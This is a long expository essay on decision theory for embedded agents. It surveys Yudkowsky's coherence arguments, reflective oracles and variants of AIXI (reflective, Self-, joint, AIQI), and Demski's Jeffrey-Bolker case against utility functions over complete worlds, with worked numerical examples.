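Yudkowsky describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments, not proofs. For the rigorous result he cites Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he admits he can't reduce to a simple demonstration. In his summary of the theorem, every decision rule either corresponds to Bayesian updating from some prior or is strictly dominated by a strategy that does. He also grants that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. Even so, he considers expected utility the obvious "interim answer"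 for anyone checking their own decisions, because many separate theorems support it and no competitor has comparable support.

None of Yudkowsky's examples requires an agent outside its world. Emmy can lose pennies over pizza as easily as Alexei can, and the loss is just as pointless even though she knows she is made of atoms. This is probably the best reason to think that the premise survives the critique. But the examples assume that the agent knows what each trade would lead to, so they don't address Emmy's choice between the two bills, where a false belief about the action she didn't take caused the loss. The reading list at the end of Yudkowsky's essay even includes an entry on "the controversial counterfactual at the heart of the expected utility formula".

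### "Embedded agents are non-Bayesian"

"Embedded Agency" itself contains the best evidence against this reading. Demski and Garrabrant write that "Embedded agents are non-Bayesian" and add that they tend to get into wars with their future selves. Yudkowsky calls utilities and probabilities "a package deal", and if Emmy can't have the probabilities, half of the premise fails.

Suppose Emmy gives probability 0.5 to "this number is prime" and 0.6 to "this number is composite". These probabilities are inconsistent because exactly one of the statements must be true. Someone offers her $100 if the number is prime and $100 if it is composite, so the offer is worth exactly $100. If she adds up the parts, she values it at 0.5 × $100 + 0.6 × $100 = $110 and would pay $105 for it. The offer's expected utility depends on how someone describes it, so she can no longer decide what to do by maximizing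 expected utility.

Defenders can reply that the sentence comes at the end of a passage about learning. Demski and Garrabrant have just said that Emmy needs ways of revising her beliefs that account for limited resources and logical uncertainty. In the 2018 post that opened the series, they also wrote of "non-Bayesian updates" and complained that these ruin many theoretical guarantees. A war with one's future self is also a disadvantage. On this interpretation, they are describing how Emmy falls short of the standard, and they want her to come closer to it.

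This reply explains the sentence, but it doesn't give Emmy a standard she can use. Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of good reasoning for agents like her, and a rule that every such agent must break is at best part of that theory. They also write that researchers seem to be working with "the wrong basic concepts" of agency, which suggests that the inputs aren't the only thing that needs repair.

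Their silence about the axioms is also weak evidence, since Soares and Fallenstein had adopted von Neumann and Morgenstern's preferences only to keep things simple. It shows only that the authors had a working assumption, perhaps without an argument for it. They measured proposals by how much utility an agent would get by following them, and never asked in print whether Emmy should have a utility function over complete worlds. Demski later came to think that she doesn't need one.

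## The view that AIXI can be repaired from within

Demski's later doubts lead away from AIXI, but other researchers, including Hutter, have tried to repair it. They keep the aim of maximizing expected reward, and therefore the problem of the reward button, but change what the agent can believe about itself.

The most radical attempt was Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded agent, which the universe computes. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. AIXI's formula specifies how the agent forms beliefs and turns them into actions, and the theorems about AIXI depend on those details. Orseau and Ring's definition leaves open whether the best agent learns, predicts or plans at all; in their cellular automaton, it might simply be a square that is hard to break.

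Later repairs keep more of AIXI and go after one defect, which is that none of the environments it considers can contain an AIXI.

### Closed sets of strategies

Game theorists call this defect the grain of truth problem, which Kalai and Lehrer posed in 1993. Solving it requires a set of strategies that contains each player's best response when the players expect one another to choose from that set.

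Small solutions are easy to find. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma forever, and each believes that the other follows a rule of the form "cooperate until round t or until someone defects, then defect forever". After a defection, a player's best response is to defect. Before that, it does best to cooperate until it thinks the other is likely to defect soon. Its best strategy therefore has the same form, so each player's prior covers the other's actual behaviour.

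However, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the set stops working if one adds tit-for-tat, because the best response is then no longer in the set. Tit-for-tat is the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. They call this failure typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it is learning about.

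### An oracle for programs that ask about themselves

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult as if it were a built-in function. Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle in 2015.

A question to the oracle names a program T (which may toss coins and consult the oracle itself), an input x and a number p. It asks whether T, run on x, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. A reflective oracle obeys two rules:

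- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers 0.

When neither rule applies, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

Suppose a program T is built to cause a contradiction. It asks the oracle whether T itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. T can ask about itself because a standard construction gives a program access to its own source code. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that T outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

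1. Suppose r is less than 1/2. Then T outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must always answer 1. That would make r equal to 1, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose r is greater than 1/2. Then T outputs 0 more than half the time, so the oracle must always answer 0. That would make r equal to 0, which is also a contradiction.
3. Suppose r is exactly 1/2. Then T outputs 1 exactly half the time, neither rule applies, and the oracle is free to answer at random.

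So every reflective oracle gives each of the two answers to this query with probability 0.5. If the threshold in T's query were 0.7 instead, the same reasoning would give r = 0.3.

The oracle also has some freedom when a program might run forever. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict definition under which the oracle picks one value in between, such as 0.4, and answers as if T output 1 with exactly that probability. This gives every program a complete set of probabilities, and all programs that consult the oracle get the same ones.

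Although a reflective oracle reports on the output of any program, Leike and colleagues prove that it can't be used to decide whether any given program ever stops, a problem no ordinary program can solve in general. Too much information is lost in the oracle's random answers. They also prove that at least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the oracle's answers, although no one can tell at any point how close the guesses are.

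The program lists all possible questions. At stage k it holds tentative answers to the first k questions, runs the programs in those questions for k steps, and checks the answers against the output so far. If it can't extend its answers to the next stage without breaking a rule, it revises earlier ones. Each stage has only finitely many possible sets of answers, and a consistent infinite series of answers exists, so the program eventually stops revising each answer.

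### Reflective AIXI

In 2015, MIRI researchers used the oracle to define *reflective AIXI*. Its hypotheses are all programs with access to random coin flips and the oracle, including every computable environment. It otherwise chooses actions as AIXI does.

For the repair to work, the agent must itself be a program of this kind. With the oracle's help, a program can estimate the value of each action to any desired accuracy. But if two actions have exactly the same value, a program that refines its estimates until it can determine which value is larger will never act.

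Leike and colleagues solve this with an auxiliary program. If V(α) and V(β) are the values of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1, the auxiliary program outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1}{2}$$

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2, and takes α if the answer is 1 and β otherwise. If α is worth 0.7 and β is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the agent takes α. In a tie, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may give either answer, but both actions are then equally good.

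Reflective AIXI is at the same level of computability as its environment. The worlds it considers include those that contain several reflective AIXIs, so the usual learning guarantees for realizable environments apply to them. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness.

In Leike and colleagues' construction, as in Hutter's formula, each hypothesis still takes the agent's own actions as input. The agent can consider worlds that contain other agents as capable as itself, but no hypothesis describes what produces its own next action.

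### Games between equals

Leike and colleagues' main result about beliefs is that, for a very broad class of priors over these environments, the policy that maximizes expected reward is itself computable with the oracle. An agent following this policy therefore assigns some probability to the true behaviour of other agents like it. This solves the grain of truth problem for a set of strategies that includes every computable one.

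A grain of truth isn't enough if the players don't know what game they are in. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails every round. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose player 1 repeats "heads, heads, tails" and player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 wins two rounds in three, though it could win every round by always playing heads. Player 2 wins one round in three, though it could win every round by repeating "tails, tails, heads".

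Leike and colleagues show that reflective Bayesian agents can remain stuck on their current policies. This can happen if each agent has a dogmatic prior, of the kind Leike and Hutter had constructed, that makes any departure from its current policy look disastrous. Thompson sampling makes the agents explore enough to escape. If all of them use it, then in any computable game the probability that a given agent is within ε of its best response tends to one, for every ε above zero. The agents need not know at the start that the others exist.

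Wyeth and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that the 2016 version had not fully or correctly solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns ordinary Bayesian players in a known, repeated game. They fill this gap by proving that such players come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads and tails about equally often. This is surprising because a Bayesian maximizer always has a best policy that doesn't randomize.

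Several theorems had suggested that no large set of strategies could work. One, by Nachbar, assumes that for every randomizing strategy, the set also contains a deterministic one that always picks an action the randomizing strategy might take. The oracle's strategies violate this condition. One of them queries the oracle in round t about what the t-th program would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic program has a number t, so in round t it takes an action that this strategy would never take.

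Another objection, from Foster and Young, is that a rational player randomizes only if two actions have exactly the same value to it, and an arbitrarily small random change in the payoffs would destroy the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable set of games excludes changes by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal.

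This reply also shows how much the result depends on the oracle. All the players consult the same oracle, which settles their predictions of one another much as a shared convention would. Wyeth and colleagues themselves say that equilibrium arises naturally only to the extent that it is natural to give the players a common oracle.

### An agent that predicts itself

Like AIXI, reflective AIXI plans on the assumption that all its later choices will be the best ones available. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy and has to learn it. It keeps a mixture ξ of possible environments and another mixture ζ of policies that it might be following. After a history h, it picks

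$$a_t\in\arg\max_{a}\,V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h\,a)$$

where V is the reward it expects if it takes action *a* now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. Self-AIXI keeps only the first maximum in AIXI's formula and replaces the later ones with averages over its own predicted actions, so it doesn't have to search through a tree of plans. Wyeth and colleagues think this arguably describes human planning too, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

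An agent that doubts itself can miss good opportunities. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes an excellent swimmer on an island who would like to be on the next one. Suppose arriving is worth 1, staying 0.6 and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump in and then swim, so it values jumping at 1. If Self-AIXI thinks there is a 50% chance that it would let itself sink once in the water, it values jumping at only 0.5, so it stays and never learns that it would have swum.

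Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI, but their proof had two gaps. First, it assumed that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers, without giving an example of a set of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues give such an example using a reflective oracle. Second, the original proof needed a technical condition on actions the agent doesn't take, and Wyeth says this condition essentially assumes the conclusion.

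*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes that condition by making the agent explore. Its version of Self-AIXI takes a random action with a small probability τ. If there are two actions and τ is 2%, each action has at least a 1% chance at every step, and any particular sequence of three actions has at least a one-in-a-million chance. The agent's average error in predicting its own experience shrinks towards zero. An error that appears only after those three actions can be at most about a million times the average error, so it must also shrink towards zero. Longer sequences matter little because the agent discounts distant rewards.

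Kim and Lee conclude that the agent eventually comes within ε of the best value it could still achieve, where ε depends on the exploration rate. Because this standard counts only what is still achievable, an agent that has explored its way into a trap can also meet it, as with BayesExp. The swimmer would eventually jump, but in the water she would have a 1% chance of sinking at every step.

The same paper introduces AIQI, an agent with no model of its environment. For each action, AIQI predicts only the total reward it will collect over a fixed number of future steps, and it usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Kim and Lee prove the same kind of long-run guarantee for AIQI. Lattimore and Hutter had already proved that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can have this guarantee for small ε.

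AIQI still has to satisfy a grain-of-truth condition. Its future reward depends on its own policy, which depends on its predictions, so its hypotheses must cover the rewards that result from this loop. A reflective oracle is again one way to meet the condition.

AIQI bears on the expected-utility premise because it maximizes expected reward, but its beliefs are about its own future reward totals rather than about worlds. This is a disadvantage when it has to learn from another agent's history, because it then values each action by the reward the other agent's policy would have gone on to receive. Kim and Lee prove that it can fail in cases where AIXI succeeds.

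### One distribution over actions and percepts

Self-AIXI still separates its beliefs about itself from its beliefs about the world. One could instead apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. The hypotheses would then explain the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Researchers had usually assumed that this simple idea fails, which is why they studied reflective AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter examined the idea in detail and called the resulting agent *joint AIXI*.

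Let ν<sub>i</sub> be a hypothesis that generates both actions and percepts, with prior weight w<sub>i</sub>. After a history h, joint AIXI calculates the probability of the next percept e<sub>t</sub>, given the action a<sub>t</sub>, as

$$\xi^U(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(h\,a_t)}$$

The agent then plans ahead with these probabilities as AIXI does with its own, but it also treats its own action as evidence about which hypothesis is true. Suppose two equally likely hypotheses remain. In the first, the agent goes left with probability 0.9, and its next reward is 1 whatever it does. In the second, it goes left with probability 0.1, and its next reward is 0 whatever it does.

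AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 from either action. Joint AIXI expects 0.9 from going left, because considering that action raises its probability for the favourable hypothesis to 0.9, and only 0.1 from going right. It therefore goes left, although going left has no effect on the reward under either hypothesis. This is evidential decision theory, the same reasoning that led the agent in the smoking lesion problem to refrain from smoking.

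Joint AIXI also loses the guarantee that it will learn. Its hypotheses are histories that a program could generate, but its own choices are harder to compute than those histories, so its true history may fit none of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask whether joint AIXI would at least learn to predict its percepts if an adversary chose its actions.

Wyeth and Hutter test this on about the simplest world possible. The agent sends a 0 or a 1, and the world sends the same digit back as the reward. A person would notice the pattern within a few rounds. But Wyeth and Hutter adapt a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to show that, for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never settles into predicting the copied digit. The probability it gives to the correct percept repeatedly falls below one by more than some fixed amount. Because these probabilities multiply, the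 probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts shrinks to zero.

AIXI can't fail in this way because its hypotheses include the copying program, which takes the actions as input. If that program has a weight of 2<sup>−20</sup>, AIXI always gives the sequence of correct percepts a probability of at least about one in a million.

Joint AIXI has no such lower bound, because its hypotheses must predict the actions too. A hypothesis of random actions and perfect copying gives each action a probability of 1/2, so 100 rounds of actions reduce its likelihood by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>. A rival that predicts the actions better can outweigh it, even if the rival predicts the percepts less reliably.

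Normalizing Solomonoff's prior is a small correction that repairs much of the damage. The probabilities that the prior gives to the possible next digits can add up to less than one, and normalization divides them by their sum. If the correct digit has probability 0.6 and the wrong one 0.01, normalization raises the correct digit's probability to about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this correction, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct next percept tends to one in every deterministic environment that AIXI considers, whatever actions the adversary picks.

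Together, the two theorems show that the missing probability in the copying world goes to the possibility that the sequence will end. Normalization helps, which it wouldn't if that probability went to the wrong digit. Martin and colleagues interpret missing probability as death. On that reading, the uncorrected agent repeatedly assigns a substantial probability to dying in a world that only copies.

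The positive theorem is weaker than Solomonoff's. It gives no limit on the total error, and Wyeth and Hutter think it probably doesn't extend to environments that involve chance, though nobody has settled this.

They also mention a different mixture, which uses the same joint hypotheses but weights each only by how well it has predicted the percepts. In the left-right example, both hypotheses would keep a weight of 1/2. This mixture's predictions do have a floor like AIXI's, which suggests that the learning failure comes from letting the agent's actions shift the weights.

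Neither theorem describes what joint AIXI would do if it chose its own actions. In the copying world, the best policy is to send a 1 every time. A program can easily generate that history, so joint AIXI would learn to predict it. The adversary's sequence has to be uncomputable, and joint AIXI may never produce anything like it. No one knows whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments, so these results don't prove the failure that researchers had assumed.

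### Evidential choice with a reflective oracle

Wyeth's *Unbounded Embedded Agency* proposes a repaired version of joint AIXI called self-reflective AIXI. This agent has a single distribution over actions and percepts, but its hypotheses can consult a reflective oracle. Like Self-AIXI, it plans only one step ahead. Its own policy is then computable with the oracle, so its true history can be among its hypotheses and the standard learning results apply.

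One of Wyeth's examples is a robot that cleans up a nuclear site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into these rooms intending to behave properly, because it plans its future actions but never predicts them. Self-reflective AIXI does predict them, so it can learn that it tends to misbehave in those rooms and stay out. It doesn't need the special rule for recalculating past actions that Wyeth proposed earlier.

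The agent also avoids the division by zero that Emmy faced when she was certain she wouldn't take an action, because its prior gives every finite history a positive probability. But that probability may become extremely small, and Wyeth leaves open what happens when the agent reads its own source code and becomes nearly certain of its decisions. Demski and Garrabrant's worry about an agent that would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it therefore still applies.

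With a reflective oracle, it matters surprisingly little whether the agent separates itself from its world. Wyeth shows that the joint distribution and the pair of separate mixtures in Self-AIXI give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. Self-AIXI can therefore approximately learn that it is embedded, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't. The dualism that Demski and Garrabrant criticize is then a starting bias that evidence can correct.

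Wyeth also tried to prove that an agent almost sure it will keep choosing this way earns close to the highest possible expected reward. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can undervalue actions it doesn't expect to take, and he doubts the theorem is true as stated. In the swimmer example, an agent that simply trusts its plans would jump, but it could never learn that radiation interferes with them.

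### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Google that includes Hutter, develops the same idea into a theory of how such agents interact. Each hypothesis, called a universe, describes the agent, how it learns and everything around it, including other agents. The embedded agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts and updates on both.

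Much of the theory assumes that the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses. If it is, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even while the other agents are still learning. Meulemans and colleagues construct agents that meet this condition. These agents start from a Solomonoff prior over all computable universes and use reflective oracles to predict one another without an infinite regress.

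Because such an agent treats its own action as evidence about similar agents, it cooperates with an exact copy in the twin prisoner's dilemma. It can also cooperate with an agent that isn't identical. With the payoffs used earlier ($2 each for mutual cooperation, $1 each for mutual defection, and, if only one defects, $3 for the defector and nothing for the other), suppose the agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability *c*, whichever choice that is. Cooperating has an expected value of 2*c* dollars and defecting has an expected value of *c* + 3(1 − *c*), so cooperating is better if *c* is above 75%.

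Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses is enough to produce this kind of reasoning. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe. Describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies of the same agent takes only a little over 1,000, so a universe with two copies has a far higher prior probability. They prove that under a Solomonoff prior the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee enough similarity to make cooperation worthwhile in any particular game.

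Meulemans and colleagues' main result about behaviour is a proof that embedded agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In this new solution concept, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices.

The equilibrium is subjective, which weakens the result considerably. An agent that always defects learns what happens when it defects, but it can remain wrong about what would follow if it cooperated. The paper also defines an *embedded equilibrium*, which uses the true similarities between the agents, but the convergence result is for the subjective kind.

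### Unlimited computing power

Unlike Emmy, all these agents have unlimited computing power, at least in their ideal form. Wyeth and Hutter call this the main limitation of reflective AIXI, and a serious one. They add that it is unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve itself.

Defenders of this view reply that reflective AIXI is closer than AIXI to something one could run. Since some reflective oracle is limit-computable, a program exists that can be stopped at any time and gives better answers the longer it runs. Nobody has shown this for AIXI, which may be much harder to compute if its choices must be exact rather than nearly optimal. The repair thus makes the agent easier to approximate, even though it lets the agent consider more worlds.

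This is an advantage in principle, but nobody can say how long the program must run before its answers are any good. Even the early stages of Leike and colleagues' search are enormous. At stage 10, the program chooses one of 1,025 possible values as its answer to each of ten questions, which allows about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations.

The oracle addresses only some of the differences between Emmy and AIXI. It lets an agent reason about others as powerful as itself, so it removes the contradiction that arises when the world contains the agent's equals. But it doesn't help Emmy think of new hypotheses or judge a successor smarter than herself. Wyeth considers reflective oracles a reasonable model of agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence, which excludes smarter successors.

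Wyeth defends the narrower project of studying embeddedness separately from limits on computing power. A complete theory of an agent with limited computing power would amount to a design for an efficient superintelligence, which he considers a very high bar. Some problems of embeddedness, such as radiation that corrupts an agent's choices, don't seem to depend on computing limits, so researchers can study them without waiting for that theory. He admits that this risks producing a "theory of nothing", since every agent inside a world with limited computing power has limited computing power too. He also no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with such limits, because an agent with AIXI's computing power would have no use for a calculator or a scratchpad.

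## The view that expectations stay but the utility function over worlds goes

The researchers who repaired AIXI kept its goal of maximizing reward. Demski instead questioned the need for a utility function that scores complete outcomes. His *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) argues that an ideal agent needs expected values, but that these don't have to be averages of such a function.

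He calls the position he rejects "reductive utility". It has three tenets:

- A world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and an agent's beliefs are about which world is the real one.
- Utility is a function that gives each world a number.
- This function is computable, so a program that reads a description of a world can work out its utility to any desired accuracy.

Demski admits that he may be attacking a straw man, since he had heard people defend this position only in conversation. But each tenet has some appeal. If the universe consists of some basic stuff, a full list of facts about that stuff seems to determine everything else, including how good things are. An agent presumably has to be able to calculate its utility function to use it, and it is hard to see what it would mean for a brain, which is computable, to have uncomputable preferences.

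Under the second tenet, if Emmy cares about beauty and the world is made of quarks, her utility function has to contain a beauty detector that works on quarks. The tenet also rules out moral uncertainty, because once she knows every physical fact, she can't be unsure about value.

### When the agent's picture of the world changes

Emmy is too small to store even one complete model of her world, and she doesn't start out knowing its physics. If her utility function takes complete worlds as input, she has to write it in terms of whatever physics she currently believes, which she may later find out is wrong.

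Suppose an agent believes that heat is an invisible fluid. Her utility function gives 10 to worlds with plenty of this fluid in her living room and 0 to all others. Then she learns that the fluid doesn't exist and that heat is the motion of molecules. Every world she now considers possible gets 0, so she no longer has a reason to light the fire. She could translate "plenty of heat fluid" into "fast molecules", but her utility function doesn't determine whether this translation is right, because the function is defined only on the old worlds.

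This problem is called an ontological crisis, and a reviewer in the Alignment Forum's *Reviews 2020* credits De Blanc with describing it. The reviewer compares it to a problem that arises between a person and an AI meant to serve her. Her utility may depend on things in her own model of the world that nobody can observe directly. The AI has a different and better model, and somehow has to translate her utility function into it.

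People don't usually stop wanting a warm house when they learn about molecules. Demski explains this by starting from the agent instead of the universe. Beliefs are about whatever the agent can think about, so tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks, and the agent infers both from experience. If Emmy attaches value directly to "the house is warm", she can still think about that after physics gives her new things to think about.

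### Values for events

The mathematics for this is older than the essay. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey published it in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its main theorem soon afterwards. The Jeffrey-Bolker framework has no underlying set of worlds. It starts with events, or propositions, such as "it rains", which an agent can combine with "and", "or" and "not". Each possible event has a probability and a value, and the two have to fit together. If A and B can't both happen, then

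$$U(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)\,U(A)+P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

Suppose Emmy gives probability 0.2 to "the train runs and I get a seat", which she values at 10, and 0.6 to "the train runs and I have to stand", which she values at 2. The value of "the train runs" must then be (0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 2) / 0.8 = 4.

She can further split getting a seat into getting a window seat (probability 0.05, value 16) and getting an aisle seat (probability 0.15, value 8). The probability-weighted average of those values is 10, which matches the value of getting a seat. Neither the 10 nor the 16 is a final score from which the other numbers derive. A complete world would be an event too specific to split further, and Bolker's theorem assumes that no such event exists. One can always split an event again by asking how some coin would land.

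Ordinary theory distinguishes utility, which belongs to outcomes, from expected utility, which belongs to uncertain prospects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that Jeffrey's theory doesn't need the distinction, because everything it evaluates is an uncertain prospect. Emmy can put a rough value on "the train runs", break the event into pieces, find that the pieces imply a different value, and adjust whichever number she trusts less.

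Savage's theory requires more precise outcomes than this. Suppose someone is deciding whether to buy lemonade for the weekend. How much she will enjoy it depends on the weather, so the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But Savage also requires her to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including one where she drinks lemonade in hot weather if the weather is cold. Describing the outcomes more completely adds more of these impossible assignments for her to rank.

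Demski writes that he finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. One commenter had the opposite impression. When he judges an action, he thinks about what might follow, how likely each result is and how good it would be, and he felt that using the Jeffrey-Bolker framework meant pretending he did none of this. Demski replied that an outcome in Savage's sense has to include everything one cares about, which is far more than anyone imagines when choosing. People work with small, simplified scenarios and extend them when they turn out to be too simple, which Demski thinks looks more like Jeffrey's picture.

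### What Bolker's theorem assumes

Like von Neumann and Morgenstern, Bolker derives numbers from preferences. He keeps the axioms of completeness, transitivity and continuity, and adds two about events that can't both happen.

His Averaging axiom requires "A or B" to rank between A and B. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a forum post that defends the framework as a model of embedded agents, gives the example of someone who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty Museum. She should rank a visit to one or the other above a certain visit to the Getty and below a certain visit to the Museum of Jurassic Technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Averaging as a weak version of independence that doesn't directly conflict with the common choices in the Allais paradox.

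The Impartiality axiom lets us infer probabilities from preferences. Suppose Emmy values two dull events at 2 each, and combines each separately with an exciting event that has probability 0.2 and value 10. The first dull event has probability 0.6, so its combination is worth 4. The second has probability 0.2, so its combination is worth (0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 10) / 0.4 = 6, because a less likely dull event lowers the average less. If the two combinations had been equally good, the dull events would have been equally likely. Impartiality requires every such test to give the same result about whether the dull events are equally likely, and Jeffrey admitted that "The axiom is there because we need it".

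From these axioms Bolker derives a probability function and a value function that together reproduce the agent's preferences, but other pairs reproduce them too. Suppose Emmy thinks sun and rain are equally likely and values them at 1 and −1, with every other event somewhere in between. We can multiply the probability of each event by 1 + v/2, where v is its value, and divide its value by the same amount. Sun then has probability 3/4 and value 2/3, while rain has probability 1/4 and value −2. Each event's value is still the probability-weighted average of the values of its parts, and every event keeps its place in her ranking. Her preferences therefore don't determine whether she thinks sun is as likely as rain or three times as likely.

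This happens only if the agent's values are bounded, and theorists know several ways to restore a single probability distribution, such as adding axioms about which events the agent considers more likely. The philosopher James Joyce thinks no repair is needed, because reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to determine a person's beliefs. Economists have largely ignored the theory, perhaps because they traditionally distrust talk of beliefs that preferences can't reveal. For the expected-utility premise, the non-uniqueness means that an agent can satisfy all of Bolker's axioms even though its choices don't determine one probability distribution.

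### The agent's own acts as events

In Savage's theory, acts and states of the world are different kinds of thing, and only states have probabilities. So Emmy can assign a probability to rain but not to "I take the $10". In Jeffrey's theory, her acts are propositions like any others, and one probability function covers both them and the rest of the world.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* builds its case on this. It proposes two requirements for a theory of agents that are part of the physical world. The model must cover everything the agent can meaningfully consider, including facts about herself (*richness*), and nothing she thinks is impossible (*austerity*). Savage's theory fails richness because it leaves out the agent's own acts. It fails austerity because it makes her rank impossible acts, such as one that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.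 Jeffrey and Bolker remove events with probability zero from the ranking.

This framework removes much of the dualism that Demski and Garrabrant complained about, but the problem with the two bills remains. If Emmy is certain that she will take the $5, "I take the $10" has probability zero, so its value is undefined and it drops out of the ranking. She can no longer assign it $0, but she also can't see that it would have been better.

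One of the post's writers, replying to a reader, considers this an advantage. Someone might repeatedly choose between two rooms, one with $100 in it and one empty, and see afterwards what both contained. When she says that she should have picked the other room, she is learning something about the next pair of rooms, which requires no claim about what would have happened. He concedes that this doesn't explain every use of counterfactuals. It seems not to explain a single choice between two bills, where there are no later choices for the lesson to help with.

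An older dispute concerns whether an agent can have probabilities for acts it is still deliberating about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reports that Isaac Levi thought such probabilities made no sense, while Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz argued that they are meaningful and often necessary. If Emmy picks the act with the highest value by Jeffrey's formula, she is using evidential decision theory and will refrain from harmless smoking. But the framework doesn't require this rule. Joyce, a leading defender of causal decision theory, works within the same framework but calculates what an act would lead to in a different way. So the result part of the premise remains as unsettled as before.

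### The procrastination paradox

Demski's main argument against the third tenet, computability, uses the procrastination paradox, which involves a task that seems trivial. An agent may press a button on any day. Its utility is 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. Putting the task off for one more day doesn't lower its utility as long as it presses the button later, but if it puts the task off every day, it ends up with −10.

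We can write a history as a string of digits, with a 0 for each day without a press and a 1 for the day of the press. A program could compute the utility by looking for a 1 and printing 10 when it finds one. On an endless string of zeros, it runs forever.

No program can compute the utility of every history to within 1. Given the all-zero history, such a program would have to stop and print a number close to −10 after reading only finitely many digits, say the first 1,000. Given a history with 1,000 zeros followed by a 1, it would read the same digits and print the same number, although the correct answer is 10. The same argument works however many digits the program reads.

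Computability therefore rules out any utility function for which the distant future can always make a large difference. A believer in reductive utility could welcome this because it avoids the paradox. But wanting a task done eventually seems sensible, and anyone who thinks so has a reason to give up the third tenet.

In the discussion under the essay, Demski answered the suggestion that the problem lies only in how histories are described. If the first digit of each history recorded whether the button is ever pressed, a program could read off the utility at once. But the new code contains strings that describe no possible history, such as a 1 (the button does get pressed) followed by zeros forever. An agent also builds its picture of the world from what it can observe. It can see whether it has pressed the button today, but it can never see that it won't press the button on any later day.

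An agent that works with expectations doesn't have to evaluate the whole history. Demski gives it a probability of 1/2 that it never presses the button and a probability of 2<sup>−(t+1)</sup> that it presses on day t, so 1/4 for the first day, 1/8 for the second and so on. After n days without a press, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1/(1 + 2<sup>n</sup>) that it ever will:

| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
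|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6.0 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

A pocket calculator could produce this table, although no computer can calculate the utility function behind it. The agent also behaves sensibly. It presses the button at once, because pressing gives it 10 for certain and waiting is worth less.

### No function at all

The paradox was originally meant to show that an agent has trouble working out from its own code whether it will ever stop procrastinating. Demski says that his table does not address this difficulty, and that with a complicated prior even the expectations can become extremely hard to calculate. His real proposal therefore replaces the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms with logical induction, which uses prices on a market for mathematical statements as probabilities.

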